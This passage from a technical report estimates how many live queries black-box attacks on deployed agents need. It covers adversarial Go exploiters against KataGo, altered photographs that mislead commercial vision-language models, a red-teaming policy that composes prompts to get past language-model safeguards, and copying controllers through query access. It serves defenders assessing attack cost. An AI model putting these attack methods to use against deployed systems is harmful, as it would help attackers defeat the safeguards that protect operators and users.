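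But a failed transfer doesn't show that the target lacks the weakness. The gift exploiter won no games against the KataGo network of June 2022, even when that network used only 4 visits. Yet when KataGo's developer checked older networks, they misjudged the gift positions too. The older networks seem to have had the same weakness, but the exploiter hadn't learned to steer games against them into those positions.

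### What a shared weakness implies

KataGo's developer suggested that programs from different developers are vulnerable to the same attack because of the type of network they use. Leading Go programs use convolutional networks, in which each layer combines information from neighboring points. Such a network might learn a local rule for judging whether a group of stones is safe, and the rule might fail on a large ring.

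Tseng and colleagues tested this by building a Go program on a vision transformer, a network in which any two parts of the board can exchange information within one layer. They trained it from scratch on games against itself for 563 GPU-days. The program won two of three games against professionals, and Tseng and colleagues estimate it is superhuman at 65,536 visits.

Without further training, the original cyclic exploiter won 2.5% of its games against this program at 512 visits. After the researchers retrained it against the program for 409 GPU-days, it won 78% at 65,536 visits, 128 times as much search. So the weakness carried over to a very different network. Pelrine also beat the program at 65,536 visits and found this attack the easiest of the later ones to carry out.

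For an estimate of live queries, the 2.5% and the 78% belong in different columns. The first took no queries to the new program before the games themselves. The second took 328 million training steps, or about 82 million moves by the target if the software used each position four times, as before. The researchers made those queries on their own copy. An attacker with only the live service would have to make them there, and 82 million is not much of a saving on the 136 million moves it took to train the original exploiter from nothing. (The comparison is loose, since the targets differ.)

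Papers sometimes don't distinguish between transferring an attack and adapting it. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which studies attacks by agents that neither compete nor cooperate with the target, cites evidence of "strong transferability" between policy networks. Its example is an attack on one type of network that "can be quickly adapted" to another. Adapting an attack takes queries, so anyone estimating the attack's difficulty needs to know how many.

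The transformer experiment leaves self-play training and deep learning more generally as possible explanations for the shared weakness. Tseng and colleagues lean toward self-play, because a program that plays only itself may never have to judge these rings correctly. Their program became more vulnerable to the original exploiter as training made it stronger, and so did a convolutional program they trained the same way for comparison. An operator therefore can't count on a different network design or a stronger agent for protection.

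The next table collects results for exploiters that had no further training against the new target.

| Exploiter | New target | Wins (target's visits per move) |
|---|---|---|
| Original cyclic | KataGo, December 2022, larger network | 50 of 50 (200) |
| From the ninth round of hardening | KataGo, December 2023 | 66% (256), 36% (4,096) |
| Large-ring cyclic | KataGo, December 2023 | 35% (65,536) |
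| Retrained cyclic, May 2023 | KataGo, 2023, different network design | 13% (4,096) |
| Original cyclic | Leela Zero | 6.1% (up to 40,000) |
| Original cyclic | ELF OpenGo | 3.5% (80,000) |
| Original cyclic | Vision-transformer program | 2.5% (512) |
| Gift | KataGo, June 2022 | 0% (4) |

The four highest rates all come from exploiters that trained against a network related to the target. KataGo's official networks learn from a shared pool of games, whatever their size or design, and the hardened target started out as a KataGo network. The large-ring exploiter beat the December 2023 network more often than the exploiter trained against that network, which won 27% at the same setting. Training against a related network does not guarantee a high rate, as the gift exploiter shows. Still, an attacker who can run a close relative of the target may do nearly as well as one who has a copy, while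 an attacker whose program shares only the target's training method should expect to win a few games in a hundred.

### Altered inputs and prompts

Attacks that alter what the target sees, rather than playing against it, also transfer between agents. In an early demonstration, Huang, Papernot and colleagues trained agents to play four Atari games with three different learning algorithms (*Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, 2017). They worked out small changes to the screen images using one agent, then tried them on another. The changes did the most damage to the agent they were designed for, less to an agent trained by the same algorithm from a different random start, and less again to one trained by a different algorithm. Even then, scores dropped significantly in most games. The attacker needs no queries to the target, but does need the game, to train a stand-in, and a way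 to tamper with the target's input.

Newer work measures how much it helps to query the final target. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) altered photographs so that commercial AI models would describe a different scene. They covered parts of each picture, asked a model to describe the rest, and noted which regions changed the description most when covered. They then altered mainly those regions, using gradients from eight open image-processing networks. The model describing the covered pictures was either Qwen3-VL, an open model the attacker can run locally, or the target itself, which took 121 queries per image.

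| Target | Local proxy, no queries to the target | Guided by the target, 121 queries per image | Best earlier method without queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 93% | 97% | 96% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 81% | 85% | 84% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64% | 70% | 20% |

The 121 queries raised the success rate by four to six percentage points, but with 100 image pairs per model, chance alone could produce gaps of that size. Without the questions, success on Claude fell from 70% to 19%, but asking a local model worked almost as well as asking the target.

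The local version needs far fewer live queries if the attacker can move on to another picture after a failure. It takes 1.1 to 1.6 submissions per success, depending on the model, while the version guided by the target takes 126 to 174 queries. An attacker who must make one particular picture work might still choose the guided version because its success rate is a few points higher.

Success required only a loose similarity between two descriptions. When Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy checked for three keywords from the intended scene, Claude's descriptions contained all three for just 10% of the pictures made with the local proxy and 13% of those guided by Claude.

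Policies that learn to attack language models can also transfer. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) trains a program to choose which instructions to combine into a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards. After 10,000 trials on the open model Llama-3-70B, one version succeeded in 31.2% of trials on another open model, Mistral-7B, compared with 36.3% for a version trained on Mistral itself. A more aggressive version kept 98% of its success rate after a transfer. An attacker could have run all 10,000 practice queries locally. But a test between two older open models doesn't show whether the same holds for a closed model with newer safeguards.

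### What an assessor should check

The assessor should first identify what an attacker could run instead of the target. The most similar systems are open models that the target started from, or that started from the same ancestor. Systems that share training data are the next most similar, including any whose games or outputs the developer used for training. Agents that share only a training method are the least similar, but they still matter because the attacks on Leela Zero and the transformer program needed only that similarity. The assessor should also look for published exploits and game records for all of these systems, since an attacker who finds them can skip the training.

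The operator can then test transfer offline, where queries are free:

1. Run existing exploiters for the related systems against the target, without retraining and with the deployed settings. If none exist, train one on the closest relative. Include versions from earlier in training.
2. Give the records of successful attacks to a skilled person and count how many attempts that person needs to win.
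3. Retrain the best exploiter against the target and record how many of the target's responses this takes. An attacker without a copy would have to make about that many live queries to get the same result.

The first test needs more games than people tend to play. The exploiter's true win rate against Leela Zero was about 6%, so a 15-game trial would have produced no wins 39% of the time. As a rule of thumb, zero wins in *n* games rules out success rates above about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. If a win is worth 100 times what a loss costs and playing is free, an attack breaks even at a success rate of about 1%, so the target must go about 300 games without losing before the assessor can call that exploiter unprofitable. The result applies only to that exploiter and that version of the target, so the operator should repeat the test after each update to the target and whenever someone publishes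 a new attack on a similar agent.

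## Training against the live agent

An attacker with no copy of the target, no similar agent and no recordings has to learn by playing against the target, so every training query is a live query. The robot experiments of Gleave and colleagues are the natural baseline, because their exploiters had only the information an ordinary opponent has and received the result only when the game ended.

### What 20 million steps buy

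The exploiters started out moving at random and improved by trial and error. The training algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), collects 16,384 steps of play against the target, identifies which actions came before better results than expected, and makes those actions slightly more likely. It then discards the data and collects another batch. Twenty million steps allow about 1,220 of these updates.

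Training for 20 million steps did not always produce an exploiter as successful as the blocker that never stood up, and some attempts gained very little. In sumo, where falling over loses the match, the exploiter learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One target fell over trying to tackle it in 88% of games, but against two other targets the exploiter won only 62% and 45% of games, less often than ordinary opponents did. Its win rate was much lower with four-legged robots instead of humanoids. In a penalty shootout, the exploiter playing goalkeeper usually did better than an ordinary goalkeeper, though one that moves at random or not at all wins up to 30 to 50% of the time.

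Patching the target did not increase the number of queries needed for the next attack. When Gleave and colleagues trained the runner against the blocker that had beaten it, the blocker's win rate fell from 87% to about 10%. When they repeated the attack, the new exploiters won at least as often as the first one had, this time by tripping the runner.

Zheng and colleagues, who used the same runner-and-blocker game, limit each game to 500 steps, so 20 million steps make at least 40,000 games. We can convert steps into days using the decision rate of the standard humanoid in this simulator, which is about 67 per second.

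| | Steps | Games | Continuous play, one game at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One training run | 20 million | at least 40,000 | 3.5 days |
| Best of five runs | 100 million | at least 200,000 | 17 days |
| Search over 100 settings, if each got a full run | 2 billion | at least 4 million | 347 days |

The query count in the last row is probably higher than a live attack would need, because an attacker could search for good settings against their own agent or use the published ones.

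These times are short because a full game lasts only 7.5 seconds and the simulator resets instantly. With physical robots, someone would have to stand both of them up after each game, and at a minute per game this would add 28 days to a single run. The simulator also runs faster than real time, and each exploiter took about eight hours to train on four processor cores.

The same number of steps can also mean very different playing times and numbers of matches in different games. OpenAI Five makes 7.5 decisions per second in matches of about 45 minutes. Twenty million steps against it would take 31 days but cover only 1,000 matches, so the attacker would have only 1,000 results to learn from.

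### Why the count is so high

PPO reinforces actions that led to better results than others did, so it learns very little if every game is a loss.

If an untrained exploiter wins one game in 10,000, it needs 10,000 games on average to get its first win. It has a 37% chance of not winning any of its first 10,000 games, and an attacker who wants to be 95% sure of seeing a win needs about 30,000. That first win contains hundreds of actions, and the algorithm can't identify which of them mattered.

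The robot experiments would have failed under these conditions. One batch of 16,384 steps holds about 33 full-length games. At one win per 10,000 games, only about one batch in 300 would contain a win, and the whole run of 40,000 games would contain about four wins.

In practice, the exploiters had an easier start because random play sometimes won. A blocker moving at random wins less than 1% of its games, but even half a percent would produce about 200 wins in 40,000 games. The goalkeeper could start from a far higher win rate. The 20 million steps figure therefore comes from targets that occasionally lose to random play, and it could be far too low for a target that never does.

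An attacker can get around the problem by starting from a competent ordinary player, which already wins sometimes. They can also practice against weaker versions of the target, as the attackers of KataGo did, if the service offers any. A third option is to reward partial progress. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that OpenAI Five was trained with rewards for things like collecting resources as well as winning, and that the extra signals were important. An outsider can reward whatever is visible during a game, such as how long it takes to lose.

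### A theoretical minimum

Theorists have worked out how many games any learning algorithm needs in the worst case. For a problem with a finite number of situations, where each game pays between 0 and 1 in total, a standard result is:

games ≥ *c* × (*S* × *A* / ε²) × ln(1/δ)

*S* is the number of situations the attacker can face, and *A* is the number of actions available in each. The attacker wants a policy whose average result is within ε of the best possible, and accepts a probability δ of not finding one. The constant *c* doesn't depend on the other terms and is well below 1 in the known proofs.

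With 1,000 situations, 10 actions, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 3 million games times *c*.

The ε² comes from the noise in wins and losses. You need about 200 games with each policy to distinguish a 60% win rate from a 50% one by two standard errors. To distinguish 51% from 50%, you need about 20,000 with each.

The bound is only a guide to how many games a real attack needs. *Some* problem of a given size needs that many, but a particular target may need far fewer. The bound also treats every situation as unrelated, while a neural network applies what it learns in one situation to similar ones. Robot joints can take any position in a range, so *S* and the bound are both infinite, yet 40,000 games were enough. And few attackers need a policy close to the best possible. Someone who profits from winning 60% of games can stop there, even if a perfect exploiter would win 99%.

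The bound also doesn't guarantee that an attacker who plays that many games will succeed, since a real algorithm may need far more. It is most useful for estimating how the required number of games scales. Halving the acceptable shortfall quadruples that number, and doubling the number of situations the attacker must learn separately doubles it.

### Exploring on purpose

PPO explores by adding random noise to its actions, which rarely leads anywhere new. Zheng and colleagues give the exploiter a bonus for exploring, on top of its reward for beating the target. They tested four bonuses:

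- **State coverage** rewards spreading play evenly over all the situations the exploiter can reach.
- **Policy coverage** rewards situations that neither the current exploiter nor its earlier versions have visited.
- **Risk** rewards luring the target toward a chosen situation where it may be weak, by default its starting position.
- **Divergence** rewards acting differently from earlier versions of the exploiter.

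For the first two, the software measures how new a situation is by its distance from similar recorded ones. An optional step reduces the bonus's weight as training goes on, so that the exploiter ends up trying to win rather than to explore.

The clearest reductions in training steps come from tests where the attacker slightly alters a robot's sensor readings instead of playing against it. In one test, a two-legged robot had to walk past a distant line. An earlier method, which explored with random noise, lowered the robot's average score from 0.95 to 0.85 in 5 million steps. The risk bonus lowered it to −0.04 in 500,000 steps.

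But the risk bonus had no effect in two of the other eight tasks of this kind, and in the walking task the other three bonuses left the robot with scores of 0.63 to 0.91. An attacker doesn't know in advance which bonus will work, and trying all four for half a million steps each takes 2 million steps. That is 40% of the original 5 million, instead of 10%.

For attacks on opponents, Zheng and colleagues report success rates but not query savings. Policy coverage with the extra step raised the blocker's win rate from 59.64% to 83.91% and the goalkeeper's from 47.02% to 56.96%. The blocker's starting rate of 59.64% is well below the 86% that Gleave and colleagues reported for the older method in the same game. Their figure was for the best of five runs, which may explain some of the gap. If so, directed exploration mainly makes a good result more likely on any one run, and it saves queries by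 reducing the number of runs needed.

Zheng and colleagues also warn that the extra step, which the 83.91% figure includes, can take eight times as many samples. They advise leaving it out unless the attacker wants the best possible result.

### Attacking with a partial view

Exploiters in the robot games could always see their opponent. *SUB-PLAY* (Ma, Dai and colleagues, 2024) removed this advantage. In its main test, a team of predators (the target) chases faster prey (the exploiter), and the prey can't always see the predators.

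The method trains a separate policy for each number of predators in view, so three predators require four policies, for seeing zero, one, two and three. In one setting, the prey saw all three predators 65% of the time and none of them 4% of the time, so the policy for seeing none would have very little training data. The method therefore copies some of the experience from each case into the training data of similar cases, which gets more training out of the same games.

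When each predator was hidden half the time, the target caught prey that followed a simple fixed rule in 92% of games. It caught an ordinary exploiter in 73% and one trained with SUB-PLAY in 58%. The method roughly doubled training time, but Ma and colleagues count this as computation rather than extra interaction with the target. (It also keeps the best version of each policy as training goes on, and the test games needed to pick it would count as queries on a live service.)

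Hiding the target from the attacker was a poor defense. In one comparison, the target caught exploiters that saw everything in 62.6% of games and exploiters that saw none of the predators in 63.8%. The prey learned to run for the edge of the map at top speed, which doesn't require seeing much. The exploiters weren't simply better at the game, because predators that followed simple rules caught them more often than they caught ordinary prey.

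Ma and colleagues also tested a target that switches among several policies. An exploiter trained against all of them lost almost none of its effectiveness. One trained against a third of them was about 13% less effective on average, although it did slightly better in a few settings. Switching policies helps only if attackers can't train against most of them, and on a live service attackers could encounter them all by playing long enough.

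### Attacking from the sidelines

An attacker may not need to be the target's opponent. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* trains bystanders that only share the target's surroundings. When the target fought StarCraft II's built-in opponent eight against eight, bystanders cut its win rate from 95% to 8%. On a simulated highway, they cut the target's win rate from 100% to 12%.

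The attacker can't see the target's rewards here, so the method looks for ways the target could fail, such as taking damage or running out of time. A second neural network then estimates how much each step contributed to the final result, which gives the attacker many training signals per game instead of one. With two bystanders in the eight-against-eight fight, this cut training from 18 million episodes to 2 million. An episode normally means a whole game, but totals this large are more typical of time steps. If a game lasts 100 steps, the two readings differ by a factor of 100, so the ninefold saving is more reliable than either total.

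The attack needs as many responses from the target as any other attack of the same length, because the target has to be present and acting normally in every training game. The paper describes the attack as needing no direct interaction with the target, but this means only that the bystanders aren't part of the target's task.

Training against the live agent changes who pays for the responses and who can see them. A self-driving car company can't limit how often other drivers share a road with its cars, and it has no account to suspend. But the attacker has to wait for one of the cars to turn up, and if training required a million traffic accidents, the attacker would attract attention long before finishing.

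### What the attackers were assumed to know

All of these attacks count as black-box, but they differ in what the attacker observes.

| Attack | What the attacker saw during play | How the attacker learned the result |
|---|---|---|
| Robot exploiters | Its own body and the positions of the target's joints | Win or loss at the end |
| Directed exploration | The full state of both robots | Whether the target succeeded |
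| Partial view | Its own team, plus any predators in view | Catches and collisions |
| Bystanders | Nearby surroundings | The outcome and the condition of every target agent at the end |

They also share some generous assumptions. The target never changes, the attacker can play as many games as they like, and a new game starts the moment the last one ends. In every case the researchers ran the target inside a simulator on their own machines. The counts are therefore estimates of what a live attack would take if the service were as patient as a simulator. Queues, updates and lost connections would all add to them. (Attackers can reduce the count by training partly against a model of the target, which the next section covers.)

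### How fast people find exploits

Public play is a useful check because people learn from far fewer games than PPO does. The best-documented cases are from Dota 2, a video game in which two sides try to destroy each other's base.

In 2017, OpenAI built a bot for one-on-one Dota 2 that beat several top professionals. The company then let visitors at a tournament try to beat it by any means. They played over 1,000 games, and OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) describes three kinds of successful exploit. In one, the player got the computer-controlled soldiers to chase them around the map in a growing crowd until the bot's tower fell. In another, the player bought two items that made them faster than the bot early on, which allowed a quick first kill. The third was an early burst of well-aimed attacks, which took a lot of skill and was closer to ordinary good play.

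That is one repeatable trick for every few hundred games, compared with at least 40,000 games for a robot exploiter. The games are very different, so the ratio shouldn't be taken literally. The visitors also already knew Dota 2 and could guess what a bot might not have seen, while PPO has to learn to walk from scratch.

OpenAI Five, the later agent for five-player teams, was much harder to beat. It defeated the world champions in April 2019, and OpenAI then opened it to the public for a few days, partly to find out how exploitable it was (OpenAI, 2019). Writing just before the public opening, Irpan (2019) expected somebody to find "a cheese strategy" (a gimmick) that the bot would struggle with.

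Berner and colleagues report that 3,193 teams from the public played 7,257 competitive games and won 42. The first win came after 459 games, according to Player.One. Human teams abandoned 3,140 of the games they lost, some before play began. Excluding those games raises their win rate from 0.6% to about 1.0%.

Berner and colleagues count 29 winning teams, and Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) reports that one of them won 10 games. That leaves 32 wins for the other 28, so most of them won only once. Ten wins for one team is far more than luck would produce at these odds. The team may have found the kind of trick Irpan expected, or it may have been very good at the game.

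The agent had practiced for the equivalent of 45,000 years against itself. The public's competitive games add up to about seven months of play, at 45 minutes each. A search this small can easily miss weaknesses, so the public's low win rate is weak evidence of how many the agent had. The public also didn't search the way PPO does. Playing 40,000 games would have taken about 18 days at the event's pace of roughly 90 games an hour.

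### Shared discoveries and limits per player

An operator can limit how many games each player gets. This works against one person searching alone but much less well against a crowd, because only one player has to find the exploit.

If one game in 500 reveals a trick that others can copy, a player limited to five games has about a 1% chance of finding it. A thousand such players will find it about ten times between them. The limit doesn't stop the first of them from posting a video, after which everyone else can use the trick in their five games instead of looking for it. The chance that someone discovers the trick therefore depends on the total number of games the service plays against all players.

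Teams at the 2019 event played an average of 2.3 games each, so a limit of three games per team would have allowed up to 9,579 games, more than the public played. It would still have stopped the most successful team at three wins instead of ten. A limit per player can therefore reduce what one person gains from an exploit even if it barely delays its discovery.

Training an exploiter with PPO requires collecting all the games in one place, which strangers playing for fun won't do. At five games per account, 40,000 games would require one attacker with 8,000 accounts or a large group willing to pool its results. This protection ends once somebody finishes the training, because the exploiter is a file that anyone can copy and use without playing more training games.

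## Imitating the agent to build a stand-in

Attackers who can't run the target, or anything like it, may still have records of how it behaves. They can use those records to train a surrogate that imitates the target, and do most of their practice against that. The usual procedure is:

1. Collect examples of what the target observed and what it did next, from published recordings, by watching it, or by playing against it.
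2. Train a surrogate to respond the same way.
3. Train an exploiter against the surrogate, in a simulator on the attacker's own hardware.
4. Try the exploiter on the target. If it does badly, continue its training there, which researchers call fine-tuning.

Only collecting examples and fine-tuning can require live queries, and collecting requires none if the recordings already exist. The training in between may run to tens of millions of steps, but the operator never sees it. The number of live queries therefore depends on how many examples a useful surrogate requires and how much fine-tuning remains afterwards.

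Casper (2021), in *Efficient and Insidious Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gives self-driving cars as a case where imitating the agent to build a stand-in makes sense. Experimenting on a real car is slow and expensive, but there may be plenty of data from ordinary driving. That data shows what the car did, but not what it would have done if another driver had behaved differently.

### Two ways to imitate

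In behavioral cloning, the attacker trains a neural network to predict the agent's recorded action from each recorded observation. This is simple and needs no simulator, but errors compound when the network plays a whole game. One wrong action leads to a situation slightly unlike those in the recordings, where another wrong action is more likely.

Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) trains two networks against each other, the surrogate and a discriminator. The discriminator learns to distinguish the target's actions from the surrogate's, and the surrogate earns a reward for actions that the discriminator classifies as the target's. Usually the surrogate plays in a simulator while it trains, so its training includes the situations that its own mistakes produce. The reward then favors actions that return it to situations like those in the recordings, but the surrogate still has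 no examples of what the target would do after such mistakes.

Casper's version of GAIL compares actions only in situations from the target's own games, and Casper expected a surrogate trained this way to drift too. To encourage sensible play, Casper added the rewards the target had earned to the surrogate's reward, with a weight of one quarter. This could work against an attacker, because a reward for playing well may train away the mistakes an exploiter needs to find. Casper also had to train the discriminator only on examples it had misclassified, because otherwise the surrogates learned to repeat the target's most common actions.

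### How much data a surrogate needs

For a very simple target, the surrogate can be a table of how often the target makes each move. For example, the best policy against the rock-paper-scissors player who throws rock half the time gains 0.25 points a round. An attacker who has seen one throw and picks whatever beats it gains about 0.06 on average. With 100 recorded throws, the average rises to about 0.24.

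Weaker habits take far more data to detect. If the player throws rock 36% of the time and paper and scissors 32% each, an attacker needs about 4,500 recorded throws to be as confident that paper is the best move.

Most games have too many situations to list in a table, and recordings cover them unevenly. If a situation in poker comes up once in 1,000 hands, collecting 100 examples of it takes about 100,000 hands. When a player folds, their cards usually stay hidden, so the recording is missing part of what they based the decision on.

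In *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies*, Johanson and Bowling (2009) studied this problem in two-player limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes. They point out that limited data may be misleading and that the opponent may have changed since the recordings. Their method solves a modified version of the game to find a strategy that balances profit against the recorded opponent with protection against losses if the model is wrong. It performs well even with very little data, so an attacker with few recordings can still benefit from them, but has to give up some of the possible gain for that protection.

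Behzadan and Hsu (2019), in *Adversarial Exploitation of Policy Imitation*, measured how an attack improves with more recordings. Their targets were three agents playing CartPole, a simple task in which the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. An episode lasts up to 500 steps, so the smallest set, 1,000 recorded steps, could come from two episodes. The researchers trained surrogates on the recordings, with further practice in a simulator. They then looked for small changes to the sensor readings that would alter the surrogate's action, and tried the same changes on the target.

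The table shows the number of steps in a 500-step episode at which the change also altered the target's action. Each of the three targets was trained with a different algorithm.

| Recorded steps | DQN target | A2C target | PPO target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.3 | 21.6 | 74.7 |
| 2,500 | 78.2 | 151.5 | 113.0 |
| 5,000 | 175.1 | 156.4 | 173.9 |

Five times as much data made the attack 53 times as successful against the DQN target, but only 2.3 times as successful against the PPO target. An estimate based on one kind of agent could therefore be badly wrong for another.

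How much data the attacker needs also depends on what the surrogate is for. In another experiment, Behzadan and Hsu trained a policy to decide when to interfere with the target. They assumed that the attacker could force the target's worst action at any moment, so the surrogate only had to help identify when to interfere and which actions were bad. Training the surrogate on 1,000 recorded steps worked almost as well as training it on 5,000. In every case, the target lost 478 to 491 of a possible 500 points after 6 to 11 interventions per episode.

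Training an exploiter requires more, because the surrogate has to respond like the target through a whole game. CartPole is also about as simple as these tasks get, with four sensor readings and two actions. So a few thousand examples is a minimum for simple tasks, not a typical number.

More informative responses can reduce the number of examples needed. In *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Xiao, Peng and colleagues (2019) train a surrogate on the target's scores for every available action, not just the action it chose. The scores show how close the alternatives were. Recordings of ordinary play rarely include these scores, so the attacker would need a service that returns them.

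An operator can also make each recording less informative. Behzadan and Hsu suggest having the target choose at random among actions that are nearly as good as the best one, but they did not test the idea. The inequality in their printed algorithm is reversed, so it would select the bad actions instead. Randomizing should increase the number of examples an attacker needs, but the rock-paper-scissors player shows that an attacker can learn probabilities too.

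### A test of the whole procedure

Casper carried out all four steps in a simulated football game where each agent controls a team of 11. The agent chooses among 19 actions ten times a second, and a game lasts 3,000 timesteps, or five minutes. Training each surrogate took 3 million timesteps. The algorithm collects fresh examples from the target throughout training, which implies about 3 million recorded actions, or 1,000 games, per surrogate.

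In both runs, the surrogate's most likely action matched the target's 67% of the time. Casper also designed an algorithm that estimates how the target values each situation, but its surrogates matched only 36% and 27% of the time. The exploiters therefore trained against the GAIL surrogates for 10 million steps, then against the real target for 5 million.

For comparison, Casper trained two other exploiters against the target for all 15 million steps, and they ended up beating it by 11.9 and 10.8 points a game. The exploiters that had practiced against surrogates already performed well when their live training began. Casper shows this head start in training curves but doesn't say how many live steps it saved.

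At the game's normal speed, 5 million steps take about six days of continuous play, and 15 million take 17 days. If an attacker had to collect the 3 million examples live, that would add three and a half days and bring the surrogate route to 8 million live steps, still about half of 15 million.

It is not clear how much of the head start came from imitating the target. There were only two runs of each kind, and the targets were weak, beating untrained agents by about three points a game. The exploiters trained directly against the targets also did about as well against each other's target as against their own, so they may simply have learned to play football. Casper acknowledges that practice against any agent might have helped as much. The thesis does not compare these exploiters with others that had practiced against an unrelated agent, which would help settle the question.

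### What a small error can do

Even a very accurate surrogate can mislead an attacker about how well an exploiter will do. If the exploiter plays one game against the surrogate and one against the target, with the same random events in both, the games are identical until the surrogate and the target choose different actions.

Let *e* be the surrogate's error rate, meaning the average chance that it differs from the target on a single move, in the situations that the exploiter brings about. Let *H* be the number of moves the target makes in a game. The chance of at least one difference in a game is at most *H* × *e*, because the chance that any of several things happens can't exceed the sum of their separate chances. Only games with a difference can have a different result, so:

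difference in win rate ≤ *H* × *e*

With an error rate of 1% and 100 moves, *H* × *e* equals 1, so the exploiter could win every game against the surrogate and none against the target. But if the chance of an error is 1% on every move, whatever has happened before, the surrogate matches the target throughout about 37% of games. An exploiter that always beats the surrogate must then win at least that share of its games against the target.

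Guaranteeing that the gap stays below five percentage points requires an extremely accurate surrogate. It can differ from the target at most once in 2,000 moves if a game lasts 100 moves, once in 10,000 in a 500-step robot game, and once in 60,000 in a football match. Casper's surrogates mispredicted the target's most likely action one time in three.

A surrogate can also match the target's most likely action and still have large errors when the target randomizes. If the target chooses left 51% of the time and the surrogate chooses left 99% of the time, they agree on the most likely action, but *e* is 48%. The right measure is half the sum of the absolute differences between their action probabilities. Casper planned to use that sum in later experiments, after finding that a more common measure of the gap between two policies predicted successful imitation poorly.

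Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2023), in *Imitating Opponent to Win*, prove a related result for an exploiter that trains against a slightly wrong version of its target. The loss in the exploiter's total reward is at most:

1.2 × *r* × √ε / (1 − γ)²

Here *r* is the largest reward in a single step, and ε limits how much the two versions differ in any situation. The discount factor γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, rewards more than a few hundred steps away hardly matter, and the exploiter's total reward can vary by at most 200*r*. But with ε = 0.01, the formula gives a limit of about 1,170*r*, which rules nothing out. It becomes informative only when ε is below about 0.0003.

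Bui and colleagues illustrate the worst case with rock-paper-scissors. An exploiter trained against a stand-in that always throws rock will learn to throw paper. If the real target always throws scissors, the exploiter goes from winning every round to losing every round.

An attacker can't save many queries by measuring the surrogate's error first. Showing with 95% confidence that the surrogate differs from the target on fewer than one move in 2,000 takes about 6,000 moves on which the two always agree. Those moves have to come from the exploiter's own games against the target, which means 60 games of 100 moves. The same 60 games would measure the exploiter's win rate directly, to within about 13 percentage points.

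### Why exploiters end up where the recordings are thin

A surrogate's accuracy on the recordings is a poor predictor of its accuracy against an exploiter. Suppose the surrogate errs on 0.1% of moves in ordinary situations and 20% in unusual ones, and 1% of the recorded situations are unusual. Its error rate on the recordings is then about 0.3%, but it would be about 10% against an exploiter that keeps the game in unusual situations half the time.

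Exploiters tend to seek out such situations for two reasons. Training rewards anything that beats the surrogate, including tricks that work only because the surrogate differs from the target. The target's real weaknesses are also more likely to be in situations that rarely come up in ordinary play. Recordings of normal games would contain few blockers lying motionless on the ground and few of the huge rings that defeat KataGo, so a surrogate trained on them could miss the target's real weakness or have one that the target lacks.

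Another result from Bui and colleagues supports this concern. When an imitator learns from the target's games against one opponent and then stands in for the target against another, the guarantee on its performance weakens as the two opponents' policies become more different. Recordings of the target playing ordinary opponents are therefore a poor basis for predicting how it will respond to an exploiter that behaves like none of them.

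Transfer can still work because many errors don't affect the result. A surrogate may go around an obstacle on the other side from the agent, or choose a different but equally bad move in a lost position. The cyclic Go exploiter beat KataGo even though it predicted KataGo's replies from the raw network, an imperfect stand-in for the full program. The *H* × *e* limit covers the worst case, in which every error matters.

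Live play quickly shows whether the exploiter has transferred. If it wins 90% of its games against the surrogate, it should win about 18 of its first 20 against the target. If its win rate against the target were also 90%, it would win 14 or fewer only about 1% of the time, so a result that low suggests that the surrogate differs from the target in ways that affect the exploiter's success.

Those games are useful even if the exploiter loses most of them. They cover situations the recordings lacked, and the attacker can use them to improve the surrogate and train again. An exploiter that wins even 15% of its live games is also a much better starting point for fine-tuning than one that moves at random and almost never wins. For a strong target, this starting point may be the surrogate's most valuable contribution, since direct training can stall without wins to learn from.

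### Copying an agent without its environment

An attacker may have no recordings or simulator, only a service that accepts an input and returns an action. *Stealthy Imitation* (Zhuang, Nicolae and Fritz, 2024) tested whether an attacker can copy a robot's controller with only this access, without knowing what range of sensor readings is realistic. All the attack's queries go to the target, as in the large-scale copying of language models.

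The attacker guesses the range of each reading, sends the target random inputs from those ranges, and trains a surrogate on the target's outputs. The attacker then looks for the inputs where the surrogate imitates the target worst. Zhuang and colleagues found that a controller usually behaves more simply outside the conditions it was trained for, which makes it easier to imitate there. Inputs where the controller is hard to imitate are therefore more likely to be realistic, so the attacker shifts the guessed ranges toward them and repeats the process.

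For a simulated one-legged robot, 5 million queries produced a copy of the agent that earned 97% of the original's score. Other tasks were harder. After 50 million queries, the copy for a two-legged walker matched the original, but the copy for a running robot called HalfCheetah earned only 47% of the original's score.

The attack also did badly on a task in which a robot arm pushes an object toward a target and then waits for it to slide there. The surrogate reached only about 21% of the original's performance, because a surrogate can be right on most steps and still get the few that matter wrong. In this task, most of the arm's actions come after the push and have no effect, so the surrogate mainly learned to imitate waiting.

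These query counts are for copying an agent, and building an exploiter would take more. Without a simulator, the attacker cannot play the exploiter against the copy. A copy that scores as well as the original also may not share its weaknesses, because the score measures performance in ordinary conditions.

Zhuang and colleagues also found that answering unrealistic inputs with random actions is an effective defense. After 50 million queries, the copies achieved 0 to 7% of the originals' scores. Ordinary users wouldn't notice the defense, because their inputs are within the normal range. Refusing to answer would be worse, because the refusals would show the attacker where that range ends. But the defense only works if the attacker doesn't know the range, and a set of recordings would reveal it.

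### When the attacker still trains against the target

Some attacks combine a surrogate with live training. In *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) attack teams of agents by altering what one member sees at each step. They train a surrogate for each team member with a version of GAIL, then use the surrogates' gradients to find changes that should cause a particular bad action. In six StarCraft II and football tasks, the attack cut the teams' win rates from 94–100% to 0–28%.

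Chen and colleagues don't say how many examples the surrogates needed, so the number of live queries behind those results is unknown. The surrogates let the attacker work without seeing inside the target, but the attacker still has to train against the real team. A separate policy chooses which team member to mislead and what to make it do, and that policy learns by attacking the team repeatedly.

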